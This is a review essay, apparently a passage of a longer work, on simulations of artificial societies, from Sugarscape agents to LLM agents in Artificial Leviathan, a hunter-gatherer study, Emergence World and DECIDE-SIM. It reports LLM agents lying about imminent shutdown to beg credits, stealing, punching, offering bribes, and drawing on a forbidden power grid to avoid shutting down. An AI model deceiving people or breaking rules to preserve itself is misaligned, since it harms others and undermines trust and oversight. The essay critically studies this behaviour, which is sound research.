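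Spronck and Berendsen count the setting with lifelong friendly reputations and the family design without stealing as their two successes. But their definition says ethical behaviour should avoid destructive egoism. Agents with lifelong friendly reputations still stole ten times as often as they shared, and the only reason families didn't steal was that the design gave them no way to do so.

Theft fell furthest when a single theft made an agent hostile for life. Agents evolved rules for robbing hostile agents, so thieves robbed each other and often died before they could mate. This was arguably the study's best result if moral-like behaviour includes leaving honest agents alone, although hardly any agents shared. The true rate of theft may have been higher than the measured 20%, because the count leaves out agents that died before mating age, many of them thieves.

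### A way to work together

None of these agents could work together, so de Vries and Spronck (2017) added an explicit cooperative act in *Evolutionary Cooperation in a Multi-Agent Society*. Their agents need equal amounts of food and water but can gather only one of them per round. Agents who cooperate incur an entry cost, pool what they gather, and divide it equally at the end of the round.

Identical agents gain little from this except a steadier supply of food and water. De Vries and Spronck therefore also tried agents with different talents, each gathering one and a half times the normal amount of either food or water and half the normal amount of the other.

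If a normal trip yields 30 units of food or water, an agent without a speciality can alternate between the two and average 15 units of each per round. A food specialist gets 45 units of food per trip but only 15 of water. On its own, it has to fetch water in three rounds out of four and averages 11.25 units of each. If it pools its harvest with a water specialist, both average 22.5 units of each, twice as much as either would get alone.

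The simulated agents responded accordingly. The table gives the percentage of actions at each entry cost.

| Entry cost | Cooperation, identical agents | Cooperation, specialists | Theft, identical agents | Theft, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 58 | 41 | 36 |
| 1 | 22 | 58 | 47 | 39 |
| 2 | 17 | 56 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 6 | 48 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 38 | 42 | 49 |

With an entry cost of 1, specialists foraged alone only 3% of the time but still stole 39% of the time. Without the cooperative act, 46% of actions were thefts, so cooperation mostly replaced solitary foraging rather than theft. An agent can contribute to the pool in one round and rob another participant in the next.

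The cooperative act also rules out free-riding, the main difficulty of the public goods game, because participants can't withhold what they gather and agents who don't join get nothing from the pool. The experiment therefore shows only that agents will cooperate when they benefit from it and nobody can cheat.

### Agents with a moral calculus

Kremer-Herman and Gupta rebuilt Epstein and Axtell's simulation as open-source software in *Replacing Sugarscape* (2023). In later studies that use it, societies start with 250 agents, who live for up to 100 steps and need two resources, sugar and spice. They can trade, lend, have children, catch diseases and kill members of other tribes. By default, agents are greedy and go wherever they can collect the most.

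Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, replaced this greed with a decision procedure based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Before moving, an agent scores each available action by adding up its effects on everyone nearby, including itself. The effect on each agent is

h = cp[e(i + d) + γe′(i′ + d′)]

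Here c is how certain the effect is, and p reflects how soon it will come. Intensity (i), duration (d) and extent (e) describe the immediate effect. The same letters with a dash describe the expected future effect, which counts half as much (γ = 0.5). In practice, happiness means gaining sugar and spice.

Each agent weights effects on itself by its selfishness, s, and effects on others by 1 − s. A utilitarian has an s of 0.5, an egoist 1 and an altruist 0.

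Suppose an agent can take a rich cell, gaining six units while a hungry neighbour loses eight, or a poorer cell, gaining three units without harming anyone. If the agent's selfishness is s, the rich cell scores 6s − 8(1 − s) and the poorer one 3s, so the agent takes the rich cell only if s is above about 0.73.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues found that nearly all utilitarian societies survived, while pure altruists did about as badly as egoists. Altruists would starve, or move within reach of an attacker, to spare others a minor inconvenience. Even a little selfishness prevented this. The result supports the argument in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2024) that agents need some greed to avoid pointless self-sacrifice. Societies became volatile when selfishness exceeded about 80%.

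### A basic income instead of morality

Nobody can make every agent in a shared environment behave ethically, especially if different people designed them. In *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way*, Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman (2025) therefore asked whether a universal basic income could substitute for ethical behaviour. They left the agents greedy but gave each one a fixed amount of sugar and spice at every step.

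Greedy societies rarely died out when they received a small income. Without income, 69 of 200 died out. With one unit of sugar and one of spice per step, only two did, the same number as among utilitarian societies with no income. Larger incomes worked less well. Ten societies died out with two units of each, 56 with three, 78 with four and 83 with ten.

Agents given an income of ten units of each resource died at an average age of 30 steps, compared with 42 steps without any income. Disease explains much of this difference. Illness can raise an agent's metabolism, and sick agents would often starve without help, but a large income keeps them alive long enough to infect many others. With ten units of each resource, about three quarters of the population was ill. An income of one unit of each resource can support only agents with the lowest metabolism, so most still have to gather food.

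The comparison with utilitarians is somewhat unfair because the landscape creates extra resources to provide the basic income, whereas the utilitarian societies had only what it normally produced. A real basic income would need a source of funding.

In a second study from 2025, *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski made fighting slightly more attractive. An agent can attack any member of another tribe that is poorer than itself. The attacker always wins, kills its victim and takes some of the victim's resources, up to a fixed limit. Being rich therefore protects an agent from attack. A basic income adds little protection, because the attacker receives the same payment as the victim.

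The researchers raised the limit on loot from two units to three and the number of tribes from three to four. With the extra tribe, an agent may initially attack about three quarters of the population, up from about two thirds. The next table shows how many of 200 societies died out.

| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy, no income | Greedy, one unit of each per step | Utilitarian, no income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
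| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Among societies with an income, one extra unit of loot raised the number of extinctions from 4 to 117. Adding a tribe did much less damage. In both cases the income still saved some societies, but it no longer came close to matching the utilitarian procedure.

For their other measurements, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski used four tribes and a loot limit of two, which gave greedy societies a fair chance of survival. The income nearly doubled life expectancy, to about 8% below the utilitarian level. It also produced the largest average population, even with extinct societies counted as zero.

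Combat reportedly killed nearly 17% of the population per step during the first 25 steps in greedy societies, with or without an income, and about half that share in utilitarian ones. Without births, 25 steps at 17% would leave only two or three of the 250 original agents, so the 17% figure is more likely to be a peak than a steady rate. Combat almost stopped after about 500 steps, often because one tribe had exterminated the others.

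### Agents that adjust their greed

The utilitarians in these experiments give themselves the same weight whether they are rich or starving. In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, also from 2025, Kremer-Herman and Jiang let agents become more or less selfish. At the end of each turn, an agent calculates how many steps it could survive without finding more resources. If this number has fallen since its last turn, its selfishness rises by 0.01. Otherwise, its selfishness falls by 0.01.

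Again, each version started from 200 different positions. The table shows how many societies died out and how many ended with more agents than they started with.

| Starting selfishness | Died out, fixed | Died out, adjusting | Grew, fixed | Grew, adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 83 | 61 | 107 | 138 |
| 0.5 (utilitarian) | 0 | 13 | 200 | 187 |
| 1 (egoist) | 89 | 26 | 110 | 173 |

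Egoists benefited most. Their societies became about twice as large, and the agents lived 1.7 times as long and were 1.6 times as happy on a scale that combines health, family, friends, wealth and remorse for killing. Selfishness fell steeply during the violent early period because many of the survivors were getting richer. Although agents that became more generous after profiting from a killing are poor moral examples, the change reduced the fighting.

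The same rule harmed utilitarians, who also became less selfish early on and lost the balance that had kept all their societies alive. Altruists became only about five percentage points more selfish in the early period, too little to save many of them. This is puzzling because a slight, fixed selfishness had been enough in the 2024 study. One possible explanation is that the rule sends any altruist who is doing well back towards zero selfishness.

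Kremer-Herman and Jiang report that average selfishness settled at about 52% among the former egoists and 25% among the former altruists. They see the first figure as a sign that the agents found the utilitarian balance. But they count extinct societies as having zero selfishness in their averages. If the reported figures include those zeros, the surviving societies settled at roughly 60% and 36%.

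An agent adjusts its selfishness only in response to its stocks of sugar and spice, and its selfishness stops drifting when good and bad turns are about equally common. This rule isn't a form of learning, because the agent never checks whether becoming more selfish improved its situation.

### What evolved and what came built in

The 2009 agents started with no preference for sharing or stealing. Any sharing arose because agents with rules that favoured it had left more descendants. The 2025 agents had their morality from the start. Agents in a utilitarian society could not learn that greed worked better and switch to it, and their children did not inherit a greedier procedure. The 2025 experiments therefore show how a society fares when everyone is moral, but not whether moral agents would become more common.

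The 2009 results also depend on the designers' choices. Spronck and Berendsen made a theft yield more than a foraging trip and gave agents no way to guard anything. De Vries and Spronck warn modellers not to "build in" the conclusions they seek, and note that their own agents have no built-in preference for any action. However, their model has a built-in form of cooperation that no agent can abuse.

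In the 2025 studies, the peace that follows the early violence is also partly built into the rules, which forbid further attacks once a single tribe remains, however greedy its members are. The failure of pure altruism is more interesting, because a procedure that considers only other agents' welfare might seem the safest one to give every agent.

The mixed societies in the 2024 study come closer to testing whether morality can survive among selfish agents. Kremer-Herman and colleagues combined utilitarians with egoists in different proportions. When at least 40% of the initial agents were utilitarians, more than half of the societies ended up larger than they began, and at 60% about three quarters did. But these figures are for whole societies, so an egoist might still do better than the utilitarians around it, just as the thieves in Grossman and Kim's model did best when most of their neighbours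 were honest.

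## Language-model agents that hunt, farm, rob and seek protection

The utilitarian agents in Sugarscape choose each move with a formula. For a language-model agent, a researcher instead describes its character in plain English, for example as greedy or devoted to its family. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then generates the agent's decisions from that description, such as how to respond when another agent tries to rob it.

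*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used language-model agents to see whether self-interested farmers would submit to a ruler. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave hunter-gatherer agents four moral dispositions to see which would survive.

### How a language-model agent takes its turn

In *Artificial Leviathan*, a turn goes like this:

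1. The program assembles a prompt with the agent's traits, its food and land, what the others own, the rules of the world, and a log of the last 30 events the agent took part in.
2. The language model replies with an action and a reason. An agent might offer one unit of land for one unit of food, for example, because it wants a larger food supply.
3. If the action affects another agent, the program sends the model a second prompt, written from that agent's point of view, and gets its response.
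4. The program moves the food and land, and adds a short account of the event to the memory of everyone involved.

The model stores nothing between turns, so an agent's only memory is the text the program adds to its prompt, such as a note that on day 1 it tried to rob agent 4 and lost. Dai and colleagues ran all their agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations behind the current ones.

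Agents with fixed rules can respond only to what their rules cover. Patrzyk and Takáč's agents, for instance, remember that another agent is tough but not what it did or to whom. A language-model agent can keep a written history of who took what and guess at another agent's intentions. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, it can also send messages proposing plans that no rule specifies. Researchers can read the reason the agent gives for each action, although the model may not have chosen the action for that reason.

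The drawback of using a language model is that it brings in outside knowledge. The producers in Grossman and Kim's model are defined entirely by its equations, whereas GPT-3.5 was trained on text that almost certainly included Hobbes's *Leviathan* and many summaries of it. Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and escape it by handing their authority to a sovereign. If language-model agents do the same, it may be because submission benefits them in their simulated world, because the prompt encouraged it, or because the model is reproducing a pattern that was common in its training text.

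### Surrendering to a robber

Each of Dai and colleagues' nine agents starts with ten units of land and two of food, and eats one unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent can farm, rob, trade or donate. Farming yields food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so ten units of land produce five units of food on average.

The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger agent wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in strength. Strengths average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so most fights are nearly even. For example, an agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with 0.7 only 55% of the time.

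When a victim concedes, the robber permanently becomes its superior. The superior may take any amount of the victim's food or land, and in return should protect it against other robbers. The subordinate can't submit to anyone else. If its superior later concedes to a third agent, the superior and all its subordinates come under that agent. The bargain resembles the tribute that peasants pay to lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, except that here a victim can refuse it and keep fighting.

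### From robbery to a single ruler

Dai and colleagues call the society a commonwealth once everybody answers to one agent, directly or through a chain of superiors. All four runs with the standard settings became commonwealths. In the run they describe day by day, robberies initially made up more than 60% of actions. Robberies became rarer as agents conceded, and by day 21 a single agent ruled the other eight.

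The next table gives averages over 85 runs, which include runs with altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before there was a single ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Offers that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The average society was less warlike than the one described day by day. Even before anyone ruled, agents farmed more often than they robbed. Trade grew once there was a ruler, but only because agents made more offers. They accepted a third of all offers before there was a ruler and 30% afterwards. No agent ever donated anything.

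These figures count actions, not food, so we can't tell from them whether subordinates were better off. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the Leviathan took the entire gain from peace. If the ruler here committed all the robberies that nobody resisted, it robbed a subordinate about one day in four.

### How much the rules had already settled

The rules make a single ruler very likely, whatever the agents think about government. Nine independent agents count as nine separate hierarchies. Two hierarchies merge whenever the head of one concedes to the head of the other, and a hierarchy can never split, so eight such concessions leave only one. Agents that tossed a coin to decide whether to concede would also end up with a single ruler, provided that they kept robbing each other. The language model affects how long this takes and which agent becomes the ruler.

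Much of the later peace also follows from the rules. Subordinates can't attack their ruler or resist when the ruler robs them, so a ruler's robberies never count as resisted. Their prompt permits them to rob agents who are not subordinates in a commonwealth. The wording is confusing, but it leaves hardly anyone they may rob once everybody has submitted. These agents also can't move away, which is how Koubele's peasants could restrain a greedy lord.

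Much of the early conflict comes from the prompts. Dai and colleagues tell every agent that it is self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrain it, and that glory matters more than self-preservation. They also tell it to rob somebody if it has less than one unit of food. This is poor advice for an agent that still has its ten units of land, since a day's farming would feed it nine times out of ten.

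The instructions are just as explicit about when to give in. An agent that has never lost to its attacker should not want to concede, and only one that has lost to it many times should. The prompt therefore sets out the whole sequence of fighting, losing and submitting before the simulation starts. A losing streak reveals little about strength when fights are decided almost by chance, but the agents are instructed to treat it as a reason to surrender.

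Dai and colleagues concede part of this. They attribute the lack of donations to the instruction that agents be self-interested, and say that the pattern of contracts arises from "our prompt-engineered drives and constraints". They also describe the simulation as a thought experiment rather than a model of any particular society.

### Memory, group size and predictability

Agents with longer memories submitted to a single ruler sooner. Dai and colleagues reduced the memory from 30 events to 20, 10 and finally a single day. The correlation between memory length and time to submission was −0.38, so memory accounted for about 15% of the variation. Agents with a one-day memory took more than 90 days on average to agree on a ruler, and sometimes never did.

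Dai and colleagues suggest that agents who remember their defeats recognise the advantage of conceding earlier. This fits the results, but so does a simpler explanation. An agent told to concede only after many defeats by the same opponent can't follow that instruction if it remembers only yesterday. Wiping an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate also slowed the process, from 21 days to 36.

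Groups of five, nine and fifteen agents behaved much alike. These sizes span a narrow range compared with the grid simulations of Helbing and colleagues, and even in the group of fifteen, an agent could remember two events for each neighbour. Patrzyk and Takáč's societies had problems when they grew too large for agents to remember most of the other members.

Every agent used GPT-3.5, so the experiment didn't directly test how smarter models would behave. Dai and colleagues instead varied top-p, a setting that limits the model to more likely words. At 0.5, the model picks only from the most likely words that together make up half the probability. At this setting, agents only robbed and resisted, which delayed or prevented the rise of a single ruler. With top-p close to 1, some agents gave nonsensical answers. One chose to "inherit" land from its previous self, which wasn't an available action.

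This does not fit well with the comparison to Hobbes, who thought reason leads people out of war. Dai and colleagues wrote the prompts so that the most likely answer would also be the most rational one. If they succeeded, the more rational agents were worse at making peace. Dai and colleagues suggest that farming and trading may appeal less to a rational agent in this world, or that the runs were too short. But farming produces five times what an agent needs to eat, so it seems more plausible that the most likely answer was the one that followed the prompt most closely, and the prompt favours robbing and fighting back.

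Changing the agents' average aggressiveness or covetousness made little difference. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the path to a single ruler doesn't depend on particular settings, but they acknowledge that the numbers may have had little influence on the model's output. Some of the numbers would also have been hard to interpret. The prompt gives the range of covetousness as 1.1 to 1.6, but the program draws it from a distribution so wide that only about one agent in 25 would get a value in that range.

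### Four dispositions among hunters

Every agent in *Artificial Leviathan* has the same self-centred character. Zhou and colleagues' agents differ in whom they care about, an idea taken from the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle*, in which moral concern grows from the self to the family and then to wider groups. There are four dispositions:

- Selfish agents want to live long and have as many children as possible, but won't help their children or anyone else. They are willing to lie, steal and fight.
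- Kin-focused agents care for their relatives and may do whatever they like to outsiders, including killing them.
- Reciprocal agents help others who would help them in return, and may retaliate against those who don't.
- Universal agents care about everybody and never rob or fight, even in retaliation. If someone exploits them, they can only stop cooperating.

Children inherit their parent's disposition without mutation, so a disposition disappears permanently when the last agent with it dies.

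Each agent starts at age 10 with 20 health points and dies at age 20, or earlier if it runs out of points. Gathering plants is safe and yields up to nine points per turn. An animal is worth about 13 points according to the prompt, but killing one in a single round usually takes around four hunters, and a hunter that misses loses four points. The agent that strikes the killing blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. In the hunts that Zhou and colleagues examined, the killer usually didn't share in proportion to what the others had contributed.

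An agent loses ten points when it has a child, and the child starts with about three, so it will probably starve unless another agent feeds it. This puts selfish agents at a disadvantage from the start, because their instructions rule out feeding their children.

Theft isn't very profitable either. Under the baseline settings, robbing an equally strong agent succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt uses up one point and a success brings in three, so the average gain is 0.8 points. Agents rob and gather in separate rounds, so a thief can do both, but theft adds little to what the thief gathers. In Spronck and Berendsen's Sugarscape world, theft was the more profitable option.

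### Which dispositions survived

The published version of the study, by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports 20 runs with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. Each run started with two agents of each disposition and lasted 80 steps. In the baseline setting, food was plentiful and agents could see each other's dispositions. Before each round of hunting and gathering, they had two social rounds in which they could talk, give, rob or fight.

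Each of the other settings changed one thing. In the first, food was scarcer. In the second, agents had only one social round, which left less time to agree on a hunt. In the third, dispositions were hidden, so agents had to infer them from behaviour. The table shows the number of runs in which each disposition had at least one living member at the end.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Nobody survived |
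|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best when conditions were easy. According to Zhou and colleagues, they benefited from universal agents' generosity and joined in group hunts, but used what they gained for their own families. A large enough family could then support itself. Parents near the end of their lives passed their remaining health points to their children, so the points weren't wasted.

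The same devotion could also lead to the deaths of both parent and child. In one run with a single social round, a kin-focused agent with 15 points had five left after having a child. It gave the child two of them, couldn't gather enough to recover, and starved. The child died soon afterwards, though no one had attacked either of them.

With one social round, kin-focused agents often waited for others to confirm that they would join a hunt, and the confirmation didn't come in time. Reciprocal agents could see who else was reciprocal or universal, so they needed less discussion. But on the second step of one run, four of them attacked the same animal without coordinating, and the three who didn't kill it lost health points and gained nothing.

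With so few runs, some of these differences could be luck. Reciprocal agents beat universal agents by only one run when food was scarce, and again when there was one social round. If universal agents had a 50% chance of surviving each run, they would still survive all four hidden-disposition runs one time in 16. The failure of kin-focused agents is less likely to be luck. If they had a 75% chance of surviving each run, as in the baseline runs, they would disappear from all four runs of a given setting only about once in 250 tries, and they did so in two settings.

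Zhou and colleagues say that selfishness is strongly disfavoured in every setting. This seems right overall, since selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, but in the baseline setting they survived exactly as often as reciprocal agents.

More worryingly, one of the main results has changed since the first version of the paper. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported example runs with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, in which selfish agents took over when communication was limited. They attributed this to moral agents wasting too much time negotiating. In the 2026 version, selfish agents survived in only one of four runs with limited communication, while reciprocal agents survived in three. Their explanation is now that reciprocal agents need little negotiation. The ethics section of the published version still describes selfish agents as possible winners when communication is too costly.

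The model and the number of runs both changed between versions, so it is unclear which altered the result. Either way, the logs of a few runs are detailed enough to support a convincing explanation for almost any winner.

### The cost of judging others

Zhou and colleagues propose two mechanisms that they did not write into the prompts. The first is the burden of moral judgement. Working out whom to trust takes time, and an agent starts with only ten steps to live. Judging others also leads to mistakes, such as shunning a potential ally or being shunned by one.

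Universal agents avoid most of this burden. They cooperate with everybody, so they don't need to know other agents' dispositions, and they never do anything that others could mistake for aggression. Reciprocal agents need that information to decide how to treat others. When dispositions were hidden, they sometimes misjudged others, and others could mistake their retaliation for selfishness. Selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer than when everyone could identify them, but eventually the others noticed that they never shared and stopped hunting with them.

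Universal agents survived in all four hidden-disposition runs, which supports this account. Zhou and colleagues also say it explains why universal agents are the most consistently successful type in difficult conditions. But across the three harder settings, universal and reciprocal agents both survived in eight of 12 runs.

Universal agents may also do well because they are second-order free-riders, which never punish anyone but benefit when others do. In the scarce-food run that Zhou and colleagues describe most fully, a reciprocal agent and a kin-focused agent got rid of the selfish ones, and universal agents could benefit without taking part. Runs with only universal and selfish agents would help to separate the two explanations.

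### Selfish agents against each other

The second mechanism is what Zhou and colleagues call self-purging, in which selfish agents attack each other without being instructed to. In the same scarce-food run, agent 7 reasoned that agent 8, the only other selfish agent, was its most dangerous competitor because they were the same type. It attacked agent 8 on the second step and kept attacking for several rounds. Agent 8 never hit back and spent its turns trying to join the others' hunts.

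Neither selfish agent killed the other, but their fighting made it easier for other agents to kill them both. A reciprocal agent had proposed this on the first step, before the attacks began, in a message calling both of them threats. A kin-focused agent killed the weakened agent 8 on step 10, and by step 15 the reciprocal agent and the kin-focused agent had killed agent 7.

It is also an odd example of moral behaviour. The reciprocal agent proposed killing two others because of their labels, before either had harmed anyone. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme this counts as protecting the group, since reciprocal agents owe nothing to those who wouldn't help them in return.

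The evidence for self-purging is thin. Zhou and colleagues describe killings between agents as rare, and they illustrate self-purging with individual episodes rather than a count of how often selfish agents attacked each other. Agents who care only about themselves plausibly make poor allies. But two selfish agents surrounded by six others might have benefited from working together, and agents running on a different model might have reasoned that way.

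### Robustness checks

To test whether agents behaved according to their dispositions, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 guess each agent's disposition from its actions. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 78% when the agents had no long-term memory, and to 67% when they had none of the added components for memory, planning and reflection. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points.

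They also repeated the baseline setting with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Kin-focused agents prevailed in seven of eight runs with Qwen and five of eight with Kimi, compared with six of eight with GPT-5-mini. Doubling the initial population to 16 weakened the pattern. Kin-focused agents were still the most frequent survivors, but in only two of four runs.

Most of these tests measure only whether agents stay in character. The comparison between models also tests whether the same disposition survives, but only in the baseline setting, where kin-focused agents do best. The paper's claim that wider moral circles generally do better is based on the success of reciprocal and universal agents in harder conditions, and nobody has checked whether that result holds with other models. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a full run costs about $38, so a hundred runs of each setting would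 cost around $15,000.

### Did a social order emerge?

Dai and colleagues' agents end up under one ruler mainly because the rules let hierarchies merge but not split, and because the prompts tell agents to rob, to resist and finally to give in. The prompts also use Hobbes's own vocabulary, including "glory", "violent death" and "commonwealth", so a language model can easily recognise his story.

There is some evidence that GPT-3.5 wasn't just retelling *Leviathan*. A model that had learned the book's plot should follow it most faithfully when giving its likeliest answers, but with these answers the agents never got past the war, or did so late. The effect of memory also suggests that the agents were responding to what happened to them, as does the finding that they waited longer to rob again after a victim resisted than after one conceded. However, Dai and colleagues tell the agents to take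 defeats into account and to rob more if robbery works, so the prompts can also explain these responses. In this simulation, the prompts seem a bigger problem than the training data.

Zhou and colleagues agree that individual agents follow instructions, but reply that the fate of the population is emergent because no prompt specifies which disposition will survive. This reply is fair, though limited. Nobody told kin-focused agents to die out when food became scarce, and surely nobody planned some of the agents' behaviour, such as the botched hunt.

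But a result can follow from the instructions without being stated in them. If children need feeding and selfish parents are told not to feed them, selfish families will tend to die out. The researchers also supplied much of the agents' social behaviour. After a hunt, every agent fills in a form on whether the killer shared fairly, whether it was a free-rider, and how to retaliate. The researchers also instruct any agent that has received nothing after three steps to start planning revenge. Punishing cheats is therefore part of the design, as it was for Helbing and colleagues' moralists.

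The models' training data could also affect which agents survive. When dispositions are visible, agents see labels such as "selfish" and "universal", which carry a moral judgement in ordinary English. In a separate test with 144 pairings, Zhou and colleagues found that all agents except universal ones preferred to invite reciprocal and universal partners. This preference may be a sensible calculation, or it may reflect how people usually write about selfishness. Similar results from three models don't settle which, because all three learned from similar text.

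Human players also arrive with ideas about theft, which is a good reason to use neutral labels, as Duffy and Kim did. Researchers could do the same with language-model agents. They could also change the payoffs so that submitting to a ruler leaves agents worse off, for instance by letting rulers take everything and protect nobody. If agents still submitted, the model would probably be repeating a familiar story rather than responding to the payoffs. Neither study reports a test of this kind.

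## Societies of language-model agents in Emergence World

In the experiments with robbers and hunters, every agent in a society ran on the same language model. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared four societies, each running on a different model, and a fifth that mixed the models. They wanted to see how agents behave over weeks, since most tests of AI agents last only minutes or hours.

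Each society was a simulated town of ten agents, with a town hall, a library, a police station and private homes. One town ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and one on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed the models, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The researchers planned to run every town for 15 days, with the same roles, tools and rules.

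### Earning a living

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask for gifts, or steal. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, but the victim and any bystanders know who did it.

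The town has hardly any protection such as fences or guards. None of the 60 most frequently used tools keeps credits safe, so an agent's simplest defence is to spend them on energy before anyone can take them. It can also complain to the police or propose a law. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, and it can amend the constitution or punish, permanently remove or create an agent.

The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the instructions encourage conflict. Agents have a need for influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist's instructions include "take what you can". Akkil and colleagues included ready-made tools for punching, stealing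 and arson to create moral dilemmas.

All five towns had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why some towns had far more crime than others, though they may well explain why there was so much crime overall.

### Five towns, five outcomes

The table combines the paper's survival figures with crime counts from *Emergence World*, the announcement by Emergence AI, which ran the study. A crime is a completed punch, theft or act of arson.

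| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 | How long it lasted | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | full 15 days | 32 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | full 15 days | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | about 4 days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | less than 7 days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | full 15 days | 15 |

The crime count for the mixed town is uncertain. Akkil and colleagues report 237 crimes there, 115 fewer than in the announcement. They also attribute 28 acts of arson to one agent in a table but 56 in the text.

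The Gemini and Grok towns each had about 46 crimes a day, but everyone in the Gemini town survived, while everyone in the Grok town was dead after four days. Crime can contribute to deaths, because a robbed agent may be unable to pay for energy, but the Gemini town shows that a society can survive a high crime rate.

The laws passed by Claude's agents don't seem to explain the peace in their town, because the towns differed before laws could have had much effect. Claude's agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, but Grok's agents were fighting within hours of the start. One of Grok's agents, Blackbox, punched another, Anchor, who hit back immediately. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules.

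Grok's agents began fighting in less than a day, which also counts against an explanation from researchers quoted in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. They said the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

Emergence AI worries that the Claude town was too conformist, since 98% of its 332 votes were in favour. By contrast, Gizmodo reports that Gemini's agents rejected 27% of their 26 proposals. The voting rules may explain much of Claude's high approval rate. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author support it, and Claude's 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each. Voting probably often ended before anyone who disagreed had voted.

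These numbers come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the general outcome was the same each time, but without figures from the other runs, readers can't tell how much the crime counts vary. None of the four models was its maker's strongest, and the Grok model doesn't reason before it answers. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and the company ends its announcement by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software limits that engineers can mathematically prove reliable. The study didn't compare towns with and without such limits. The company has released the prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its account.

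### Lies in the crime-free town

Fortune summed up the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime, but its agents sometimes lied to get credits. Akkil and colleagues had another language model search every logged action for lies, then checked the suspected lies against the town's records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by claiming that it had none and was about to shut down, when it still had some. They found seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

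Claude's town and Grok's town each had about one case of lying a day. The raw counts make Claude's agents look worse than they were because a lie told to five others counts five times, and because Grok's agents had only four days in which to lie.

Begging under false pretences can move credits from agents that earned them to one that didn't, just as theft does. It doesn't appear in the crime count because the agent uses ordinary speech instead of the theft tool. It may not have been against the rules, either. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibitions, but the rules they reproduce don't mention it.

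Attempts at corruption mostly failed. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, only two vote deals and no bribes were confirmed in the records, and the recipient in one of those deals later refunded the payment.

### Dying within the law

The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes but died out within a week. According to Emergence AI, the agents failed to take actions they needed to survive. They could have earned credits and recharged. They made only two proposals and never voted on either.

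This town would rank second if judged by crime alone, but a society needs producers as well as low crime. The agents' deaths helped nobody, whereas the altruists who starved in Sugarscape at least made life slightly easier for their neighbours.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, studied a sharper conflict between obeying the rules and staying alive. Their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, puts four copies of the same model in a building for 13 turns. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently when it runs out. It can draw 0.5 to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. It can also take 10 units from the city's power grid, although the prompt describes this as a major ethical violation that harms people in hospitals and homes.

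An agent needs 12.5 units to survive. In the scarce setting, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and the battery also contains 10, so all four survive if they draw 2.5 each. In the richest setting, each starts with 30 and needs nothing more. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, running each ten times in each setting. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Grid taps per run, plentiful power | Grid taps per run, scarce power | Agents surviving, scarce power |
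|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
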